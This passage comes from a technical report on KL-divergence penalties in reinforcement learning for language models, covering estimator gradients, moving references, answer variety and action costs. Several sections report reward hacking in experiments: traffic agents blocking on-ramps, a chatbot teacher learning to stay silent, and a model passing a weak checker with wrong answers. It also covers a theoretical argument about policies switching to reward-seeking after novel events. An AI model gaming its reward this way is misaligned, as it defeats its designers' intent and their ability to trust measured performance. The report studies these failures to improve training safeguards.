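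*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out how the penalty breaks this tie. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct text by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Correct texts therefore keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference, and so do wrong texts. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong text also approaches zero, and the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers share the remaining 0.50. In the limit, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

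Of all policies that are always correct, the reference policy conditioned on being correct has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. If the reference is correct with probability A, this divergence is −log A, or about 2.3 for A = 0.1. A policy that always repeats one correct text has a divergence of about 6.9 if the reference gives that text a probability of 0.001.

The share of correct answers at the optimum is

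A exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A exp(1/β)]

Reaching 90 per cent correct requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference starts at 10 per cent, and β ≈ 0.45 if it starts at 50 per cent. With β at 0.23 for both, the stronger model's optimum would be about 99 per cent correct. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target share first and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of A.

All this assumes that the model can represent the optimum. Dymetman built a small example in which it can't. A text consists of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first symbol equals the last, so 9 of the 27 possible texts are correct. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the third.

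With β = 0.2, the best policy found in training put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The reference conditioned on correctness would have given about 49 per cent to the six correct texts that the model had dropped. When β is small, even a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, so a model that cannot be both correct and varied loses variety. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the target, and gradient ascent still collapsed at very small β.

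The example is far simpler than a language model, and Dymetman presents collapse in larger models as a qualitative prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a benefit of the same mathematics. Minimising KL(π, π*) only requires the policy to put its probability somewhere in the region of high reward, so the textbook argues that training can move the model towards the new task without disturbing what it already knows. Both effects can occur in the same model, which may keep its knowledge of other tasks while losing some of its ways of solving this one.

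### A reference that moves

Many algorithms also use a KL divergence between the policy and its own previous version. This looks like the same penalty, but it doesn't move the optimum. Suppose each training step finds the best policy under a penalty for leaving the policy of the step before. By the formula, each step multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales them, so after k steps the result is proportional to

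ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

where ref is now only the starting point. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the first step gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, and the second gives 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. After four steps the policy is at 0.00, 0.04 and 0.96, the same as the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 0.25. With more steps, the third answer's probability approaches 1, as it would without any penalty. The policy then barely changes from one step to the next, and the penalty vanishes.

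The moving penalty therefore limits the size of each step, which keeps training stable. Clipping also does this, by removing the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a certain ratio in one update. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with suitable settings, limiting an estimate of the KL divergence is equivalent to limiting this ratio. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1. Its standard form clips changes relative to the policy that wrote the latest batch of answers and also penalises divergence from a frozen reference policy, but only the penalty changes which policy is best.

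An entropy bonus also still affects the policy at convergence, because its reference is always the uniform distribution. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes a method whose target includes both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the old policy. Once such a method converges, only the entropy bonus still affects which policy it has converged to.

A step limit can still affect the final model if training stops early. In the example, a designer who stopped after four steps would get a policy that the unpenalised objective does not favour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as implicit regularisation. According to the paper, the formal Bayesian result probably does not hold for this case, but such results are only a rough guide to practical training anyway.

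Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current model, which falls between using a fixed reference and a moving one. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one stage of training uses the previous stage's optimum as its reference, the exponents r(y)/β from the two stages add up. If every stage has the same rewards and weight and reaches its optimum, the optimum after k resets is the same as with the original reference and a weight of β/(k + 1). For example, three resets at β = 1 give the optimum for β = 0.25. The penalty's effect vanishes as the number of resets grows without limit.

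This fits the remark in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. It also means that two runs with the same β but different numbers of resets have different objectives. A designer who adds resets only to speed up training also weakens the penalty, perhaps unintentionally.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, so the reference changes gradually. If the policy stops changing, the average converges to it and the penalty goes to zero, as it does when the reference is the previous policy.

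### Two estimates of the divergence

Everything so far concerns the written formula. The program that trains the model may optimise something else, because it cannot add up over all possible texts. It samples some texts from the policy and estimates the divergence from those. Two estimates are common:

K1 = log[π(y) / ref(y)]

K3 = ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log[ref(y) / π(y)]

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, meaning their average over many samples equals the true divergence. For the β = 1 optimum in the example, K1 is −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32 for the three answers, and K3 is 0.30, 0.05 and 0.58. Both average 0.34 when weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

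Training uses the gradient of the average estimate, however, not the average itself. The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A change in the policy affects the average by altering both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer occurs, and a correct gradient includes both effects.

Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, and each option captures only one effect. If they subtract it from the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and makes answers with a large penalty less frequent. If they add it to the loss, which the program differentiates and reduces directly, the program holds the sampled answers fixed and changes only their estimates.

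For K1, the effect captured in the loss averages exactly zero, because the changes in log π(y), weighted by π(y), sum to the change in total probability, and total probability is always 1. The other effect is therefore the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct. K1 in the loss only adds noise and does not pull the policy towards the reference.

K3 has an extra term, ref(y)/π(y), which changes the result in both places. For a single choice of answer, the table gives the gradient averaged over samples from the current policy.

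| Estimate and place | What the average gradient reduces |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π, ref), as intended |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π, ref) − KL(ref, π) |
| K3 in the loss | KL(ref, π) |

K3 is the most dangerous estimator to use in the reward because it can push the policy further from the reference, even though it is a sensible measure of how far the policy has drifted. Suppose an answer has probability 0.7 under the reference but only 0.05 under the current policy. K1 is then −2.6, and subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus that makes the answer more common again. K3 is 10.4, so subtracting it penalizes the answer heavily and makes it even rarer.

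K3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference, but it leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give its formula as

β ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Answer | Intended, β = 1 | K3 in the loss, β = 1 | Intended, β = 0.25 | K3 in the loss, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
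| First | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

At β = 1, K3 in the loss gives more probability to the best answer than the designer intended, and at β = 0.25 it gives less. No single correction to β would reproduce the intended optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the change in rewards that would make the two formulas agree. At β = 1, the program behaves as if the rewards were 0, 0.61 and 2.42 instead of 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the ranking of the answers but widens the gap between the best and the second-best.

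Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a simulated choice among 100 actions, where training with K3 in the loss converged to this other optimum. They also mention that half the square of K1, though a biased estimate, has the correct gradient when placed in the loss. An accurate estimate of the divergence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct penalty.

In this report's terms, the change in the optimum from using K3 in the loss is intended if the designer knowingly chose KL(ref, π), and accidental if the designer wrote down KL(π, ref) and assumed that the program implemented it. Tang and Munos call the practice a bug and say that its pull towards the reference is "completely incidental". They contrast this with other researchers who treat the opposite divergence as one design option among several.

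### Does the difference matter in training?

Shah and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 questions from the MATH benchmark. The base reward was for a correct final answer. They put K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight in both models. K1 in the loss made training unstable at some weights for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled those without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

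The researchers then tested the models from the two stable methods on two sets of mathematics questions and on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored on average 6.21 per cent higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics and 19.06 per cent higher on science. These gains are relative, so 19.06 per cent would raise a score of 40 to about 47.6. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94 per cent) than on science (3.65 per cent). K1 in the reward was therefore better for both models, but the results don't establish that it helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

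Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss captures both effects, so the gradient is correct even for K3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way with β = 0.1. Every method with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone, and K3 in both places did best on the science subjects. This suggests that the problem is the biased gradient rather than K3 itself.

The accuracy gains still don't show that training came closer to the intended optimum, because accuracy doesn't include the penalty. The same β can also pull the policy toward the reference more strongly in one method than in the other. Larger values of β lowered accuracy throughout these experiments, and training with no penalty did best in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs. Part of the advantage of K1 in the reward could therefore come from a weaker pull at the same β. Shah and colleagues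 compared the models' entropy and their divergence from the reference, but could not explain the performance gap.

Tang and Munos avoided having to compare weights by plotting reward against divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001 and found similar curves for the correct gradient and for K3 in the loss. The policy had stayed close to the reference, where KL(π, ref) and KL(ref, π) are nearly equal. They then trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, a reference it started much further from. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The choice of method seems to matter most when the policy is far from the reference.

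### Repairs and a further complication

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also reports that K3 in the loss can destabilise training when a token (a word or part of a word) has become much less likely than it was under the reference. The gradient for such a token contains the factor ref(y)/π(y), which has no upper limit. DeepSeek's researchers multiplied K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This ratio changes with the current policy, so the gradient of the product also includes the policy's effect on how often the token occurs. The ratio also corrects for samples from an older policy, which would otherwise make even K1 in the reward inexact.

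*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states that nearly every implementation of GRPO gets the gradient wrong. It advises developers to put K1 in the reward until software libraries include a corrected K3.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that this advice has a drawback in GRPO itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the reward already includes the KL penalty, this division rescales the penalty too. Suppose four answers are all correct and their K1 values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their rewards differ only in the penalty. Their scores are then 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty's weight, β, is 1 or 0.001. Shah and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so their results for K1 in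 the reward don't settle how it performs in GRPO.

Yao and colleagues also show that the usual penalty in the loss penalizes each word only for its own divergence. It leaves out how an early word affects divergence later in the answer by changing which words are likely to follow. Their method first calculates GRPO's scores from correctness alone. It then subtracts from each word's score β times the sum of K1 for that word and all the words after it. In their main experiment with a large model, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct, and it kept the model closer to the reference than the usual penalties in the loss did.

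## Whether KL penalties serve their purpose

A correctly computed penalty may still fail to do what the designer added it for. Developers have two main reasons for using one: to limit the damage from errors in the reward, and to keep a model's answers varied. The argument for the penalty as protection has three premises:

- The reward is less reliable for answers that the reference policy would rarely give.
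- KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved towards such answers.
- The reference policy itself behaves acceptably.

If all three hold, a charge for divergence should keep the policy where the reward is accurate and the behaviour tolerable.

### Rewards become less reliable with distance

The evidence for the premise about the reward is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used two reward models, which are programs that score answers. A "gold" model stood in for the truth, and language models trained on the scores of a simpler proxy, which agreed closely with it on the starting model's answers. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score roughly follows

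d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is back where it started at about 55.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. These methods tend to exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

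A KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. When Gao and colleagues varied its weight, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A penalised run settled at a smaller divergence, but an unpenalised run had the same gold score when it passed that point, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Because the penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, they set its weight to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

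This fits the case of a moving reference, where small training steps produce the same series of policies as a fixed penalty does when β shrinks. A fixed penalty determines where in this series training stops. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and later work has examined cases in which the policies in the series are themselves bad.

### Errors with no practical limit

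KL divergence can be a poor measure of how much a policy can exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward for an answer into the answer's true quality and an error. The error is heavy-tailed, meaning it is occasionally very large, if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise, it is light-tailed.

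Their theorem applies when the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy earns more than that reward while staying within that divergence. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, for a constant c, while keeping relative probabilities the same among those answers and among the rest. Each of the high-scoring answers earns at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. As t grows, the policy gives these answers less often, and the divergence falls to zero.

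The table applies this with c = 10 to two reference policies. Under the first, the reward is heavy-tailed and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Under the second, it is light-tailed and exceeds t with probability exp(−t).

| Rewards | Threshold t | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
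| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With a divergence of 0.0003, the policy writes almost exactly what the reference would. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality hardly changes, so nearly all of the rise in reward is error. No value of β prevents this, because the sum Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite and the penalised score has no maximum.

If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero, so the designer should instead weaken the penalty. This result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is exact when quality is below −1 or above 1, but errors have a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between those values. As the score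 required to keep an answer rises, the answers kept are increasingly mediocre ones with large errors, and their average quality falls back to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The catastrophe in the theorem therefore seems unlikely for these models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. If errors are light-tailed, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty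 alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

A reward with fixed upper and lower limits cannot be heavy-tailed, so the theorem does not apply to rewards from a program that marks answers 0 or 1. Clipping an unlimited reward also prevents heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it would remove a trading program's incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Counting the states a policy reaches

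An agent that takes many steps has another way to escape the penalty. Small changes in its choices can add up until it reaches situations that the reference policy almost never meets. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure how often the trained policy visits each combination of state and action, compared with the reference. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

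χ² = Σ π(x) [π(x) / ref(x) − 1]

where x is a state together with an action, and π(x) and ref(x) are the shares of time that the two policies spend there, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared measure reacts much more strongly to rare behaviour. A policy that always does something to which the reference gives a share of 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a χ² of 9. If the share is 0.001, the KL divergence is 6.9 and χ² is 999.

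They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

with both gains relative to the reference and measured in standard deviations of its rewards. For ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing, because the lower limit is −0.25. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a guarantee of this kind.

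The agents were trained on proxies with known faults. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
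|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The usual penalty on actions prevented disaster in all four tasks, which is the best evidence here that it works as a safeguard. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, the resulting policy was no real improvement on the reference policy. Applying the penalty to states produced nearly all of the further gain in the glucose task, and switching from KL to χ² added little. For the chatbot, penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent because each answer is a complete episode, and the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and states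 to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the experimenters chose each weight using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot see. The comparison with no penalty also uses fully trained policies, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that stopping training early would have worked as well as a penalty.

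### A reference that imitates trusted people

The reference policy for a language model is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Even if those people never behave badly, the model only estimates what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does not keep a policy close to how those people would behave.

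Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but an imitator that is unsure gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. A policy that always presses the button has a divergence from the imitator of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Training an imitator makes KL(person, imitator) small, but this does not limit KL(policy, person).

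Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all programs that could have produced the human data. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight. For every program that imitates people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then pursues high reward. Data from before the event cannot change the two programs' relative weights. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the shorter one's weight. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour and add at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, to the total KL divergence, however long the behaviour continues.

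The instructions are short when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More human data helps only by including more of the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but had difficulty finding a workable weight. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, but a larger weight prevented the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit on the KL divergence over a whole chat.

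With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counts as neutral and receives a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the 20 nats at the start. After that, staying silent added little KL divergence because Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less often, but GPT-3.5 still rated the unmodified model's teaching as better in 85 per cent of comparisons. A strategy that uses 10 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing.

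With the same total KL budget, longer chats had a lower divergence per word than shorter ones, but silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Developers who monitor divergence per word could therefore miss the change.

The ideal imitator is far from any real language model, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. The experiment also does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe, since silence is simple for other reasons. It does confirm that a policy can change its behaviour lastingly while incurring only one modest KL penalty.

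Cohen and colleagues still think KL is a better choice than some alternatives. Under a limit on total variation, another common measure of distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. They would change the imitator so that it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three plausible models say 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the action gets 0. Any leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given divergence of this cautious imitator is within the same divergence of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

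### How far, and in which direction

Errors in a reward are not always rare or extreme. A program that tests code may simply accept some wrong programs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.)

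If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL penalty keeps the divergence from the reference to at most (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of answers that the checker accepts at the start. The probability of a hack can then change by at most the square root of half that limit. For p = 0.5 and β = 10, the divergence stays below 0.05 nats and the probability of a hack changes by at most 0.16. For β = 0.001, the limit on the divergence is 500 nats, which does not constrain hacks.

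The guarantee limits the size of the change but not its direction. If we swapped the labels "correct" and "hack" among the accepted answers, the checker's verdicts, the reference and the penalty would stay the same, so training would proceed exactly as before. Training that made hacks rarer under the old labels would then make correct answers rarer under the new ones. Therefore, no method that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers.

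The optimum under the penalty leads to the same conclusion, because hacks make up the same share of accepted answers there as in the reference policy. If the reference gives 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent hacks and 40 per cent rejected answers, then at small β the optimum gives about half correct answers and half hacks. The penalty still helps, because without it a policy that produces only hacks would also be optimal.

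Moya and colleagues taught a small language model with demonstrations in those same proportions. The task was to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent of answers were correct and almost all the rest were hacks. They then audited accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer each update away from known hacks. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them. The improvement came from new information about the answers, which a KL penalty does not supply.

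### Variety among the answers

Korbak and colleagues defended the penalty even when the reward is perfect, because it preserves variety. How much it preserves depends on the reference and on β. Among equally rewarded answers, the optimum keeps the reference's proportions, even when they are lopsided. If one correct method has a reference probability of 0.099 and another has 0.001, the second gets only 1 per cent of their combined probability, however small β is. When answers have different rewards and β is small, even a slight difference in reward changes their relative odds greatly. With β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

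The penalty also does little to discourage a learner from repeating one answer, even though the optimal policy would still give varied answers. At β = 0.001, a policy that always gives the same correct answer, with a reference probability of 0.001, loses only 0.007 of a reward of 1.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the ordinary objective of maximising average reward. In its simplified model, the upward push on an answer equals the answer's current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the pushes are 0.15 and 0.10, and the more probable answer's lead grows although it is no better. A KL penalty opposes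 this drift but does not remove its cause.

The proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. The drift weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks with them. With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer average reward alone, and its unique optimum keeps both answers in their original proportions. The dispute is therefore partly about what training does before it reaches that optimum.

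In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group answers into strategies, such as different ways of solving an equation, and treat each one as a single option with a fixed reward. They prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

Whether this applies depends on what the model can control. Suppose the reference uses four strategies equally often, one of which succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If the model can only choose between strategies, then at β = 0.01 the best one gets about 98 per cent of the probability. If it can raise the probability of each correct text separately, the best strategy gets only about 27 per cent, because all correct texts keep their original proportions relative to one another. Real models are in between,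 since raising one text's probability also raises that of similar texts. Limited control also explains the result in Dymetman's small example, where the model could not represent the varied optimum.

Experiments support doubts about whether KL penalties serve their purpose. Huang, Xu and Li trained models from two families with several algorithms, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems eventually collapsed in every case. Their own method, which prompts the model with different strategies and stops any one of them from dominating, stayed stable and scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than the methods they compared it with.

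A less drastic response is to keep the penalty and change the reference. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) multiplies the reference probabilities by a guide function that favours less explored answers. In the example of the two correct methods, multiplying the rare one's probability by 10 raises its share from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Correctness is unknown in advance, so the guide is based on signs such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. On three mathematics benchmarks, this improved both the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 256 does. *SAGE* also cites GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that training with a KL penalty can be poor at exploiting good answers as well as at finding new ones, and who proposed changing the reward instead.

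### Dropping the penalty for checked answers

Many developers who train on automatically checked answers have removed the KL penalty. DAPO, a prominent successor to GRPO, has none, and Lee and colleagues list other projects from 2025 that also dropped it. If the penalty's purpose is to protect against reward errors, these developers have less need for it. A reward model learns from a limited set of answers and may misjudge others, whereas a program that compares a final answer with a known solution is as accurate on unusual texts as on familiar ones. Removing the penalty also avoids computing the reference model's probability for every answer.

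Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on trusted and untrusted rewards, without a KL penalty in either case. When the reward came from running test cases, accuracy on new programming problems improved steadily, and answers were still about 5,300 tokens long after 100 steps. When the reward was one of four measures of the model's own certainty, accuracy rose at first and then stalled or fell, and answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because the model had learned to increase its certainty by giving short answers. A trustworthy reward was enough to keep training stable over this short run, but the experiment did not test whether a KL penalty would have stabilized training on the untrusted rewards.

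Even with a correct reward, a model can get worse at new problems over longer runs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO. Its score on a separate set of competition problems peaked and then fell, while its reward for correct answers kept rising. This happened because the model was learning patterns that worked on the training questions but did not carry over to new ones, not because the checker made errors.

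When training restarted from the peak, with that version of the model as the reference, KL penalties with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall in performance. A weight of 1 prevented the fall by stopping progress altogether. An estimator with the correct gradient produced the same pattern, so the bias of K3 does not explain it. Penalizing divergence from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, which is unsurprising because the base model is much worse at the task than the policy.

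Their explanation is that the KL term penalizes a policy for writing what the reference would not, but barely penalizes it for abandoning good solutions that the reference had. Larger weights sharply reduced KL(π, ref) but had much less effect on KL(ref, π), which measures the loss of those solutions. Including one correct answer from the reference in every group of training answers did work, because it kept the model training on solutions it already had.

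Other developers have kept the penalty. DeepSeek's researchers corrected its gradient for DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than removing it, and Lee and colleagues argue that removing it makes reward hacking and overfitting to sparse rewards more likely. The checker in the digit task shows how that can happen with a reward that looks objective.

Using a checker justifies dropping the KL penalty only if the penalty was meant to guard against errors in the reward, and only to the extent that the checker is reliable. A designer may still want the penalty to keep answers varied, even if the checker is perfect. Better checking also does not solve overfitting, which is a problem with the learner, although the evidence so far suggests that a KL penalty does not solve it either.

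The protection a KL penalty gives depends on its weight. DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. At that weight, the 20 nats of divergence that let the silent teacher abandon teaching would reduce the reward by 0.02, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. Removing so small a penalty gives up little protection. A weight large enough to deter such a change would also discourage many improvements, and a designer who cannot accept that loss needs better information about which answers are good.

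## Costs on actions, answer length and side effects

A KL penalty charges a policy for departing from another policy. Designers can also charge an agent directly for what it does: for each step it takes, each unit of energy it uses, each word it writes, or each lasting change it makes to its surroundings. For a cost that comes in units, the penalised score is

expected base reward − c × expected number of units

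The weight c is the smallest increase in expected base reward that makes an extra step worth taking. With c = 0.01 per step, the best policy gives up any increase smaller than 0.01 if getting it takes an extra step.

Raising the price can never make the best policy use more units. Suppose policy X is best at a low price and policy Y at a higher one. X scores at least as well as Y at the low price, and Y scores at least as well as X at the high price. Adding these two inequalities cancels the base rewards and leaves

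(high price − low price) × (units used by X − units used by Y) ≥ 0

so Y uses no more units than X. Its base reward can't be higher either, since Y would then have beaten X at the low price too.

### Real costs and stand-ins

Some costs fall on the designer, who can then calculate the penalty from information outside the training problem. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents to a company, and 1,000 tokens cost it 0.1 cents. One token then costs 0.00001 of a correct answer, so the per-token penalty c should be 0.00001. If accuracy falls under this penalty, the company has saved more on tokens than it lost on wrong answers, so the drop is intended.

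Other costs are proxies for something harder to measure. A designer may penalize sudden changes in motor commands to get smooth motion, or penalize every action to make the agent cautious. No real expense determines the size of these penalties, so the designer has to adjust them by watching what the agent does. The agent may also reduce the penalty without behaving as the designer wanted, for example by taking few but drastic actions when the designer wanted caution.

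Such a cost can strongly shape a robot's behaviour. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to move at a chosen speed, with a penalty on the mechanical energy its motors used. Without a programmed gait, the robot learned to walk at low speed, trot at medium speed and bounce a little like a galloping animal at high speed. On rough ground, the same approach produced irregular steps.

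A reward for speed alone hardly distinguishes between these motions, because many ways of moving the legs reach the same speed. When policies nearly tie on base reward, even a small penalty decides between them, and the agent gives up almost no base reward. Saving energy matters in itself for a robot with a battery, but in this study the energy penalty also served as a proxy for natural movement, because natural gaits tend to save energy. The same penalty would discourage high steps, which a designer might want so that the robot can clear obstacles it can't see.

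### A step cost on a small grid

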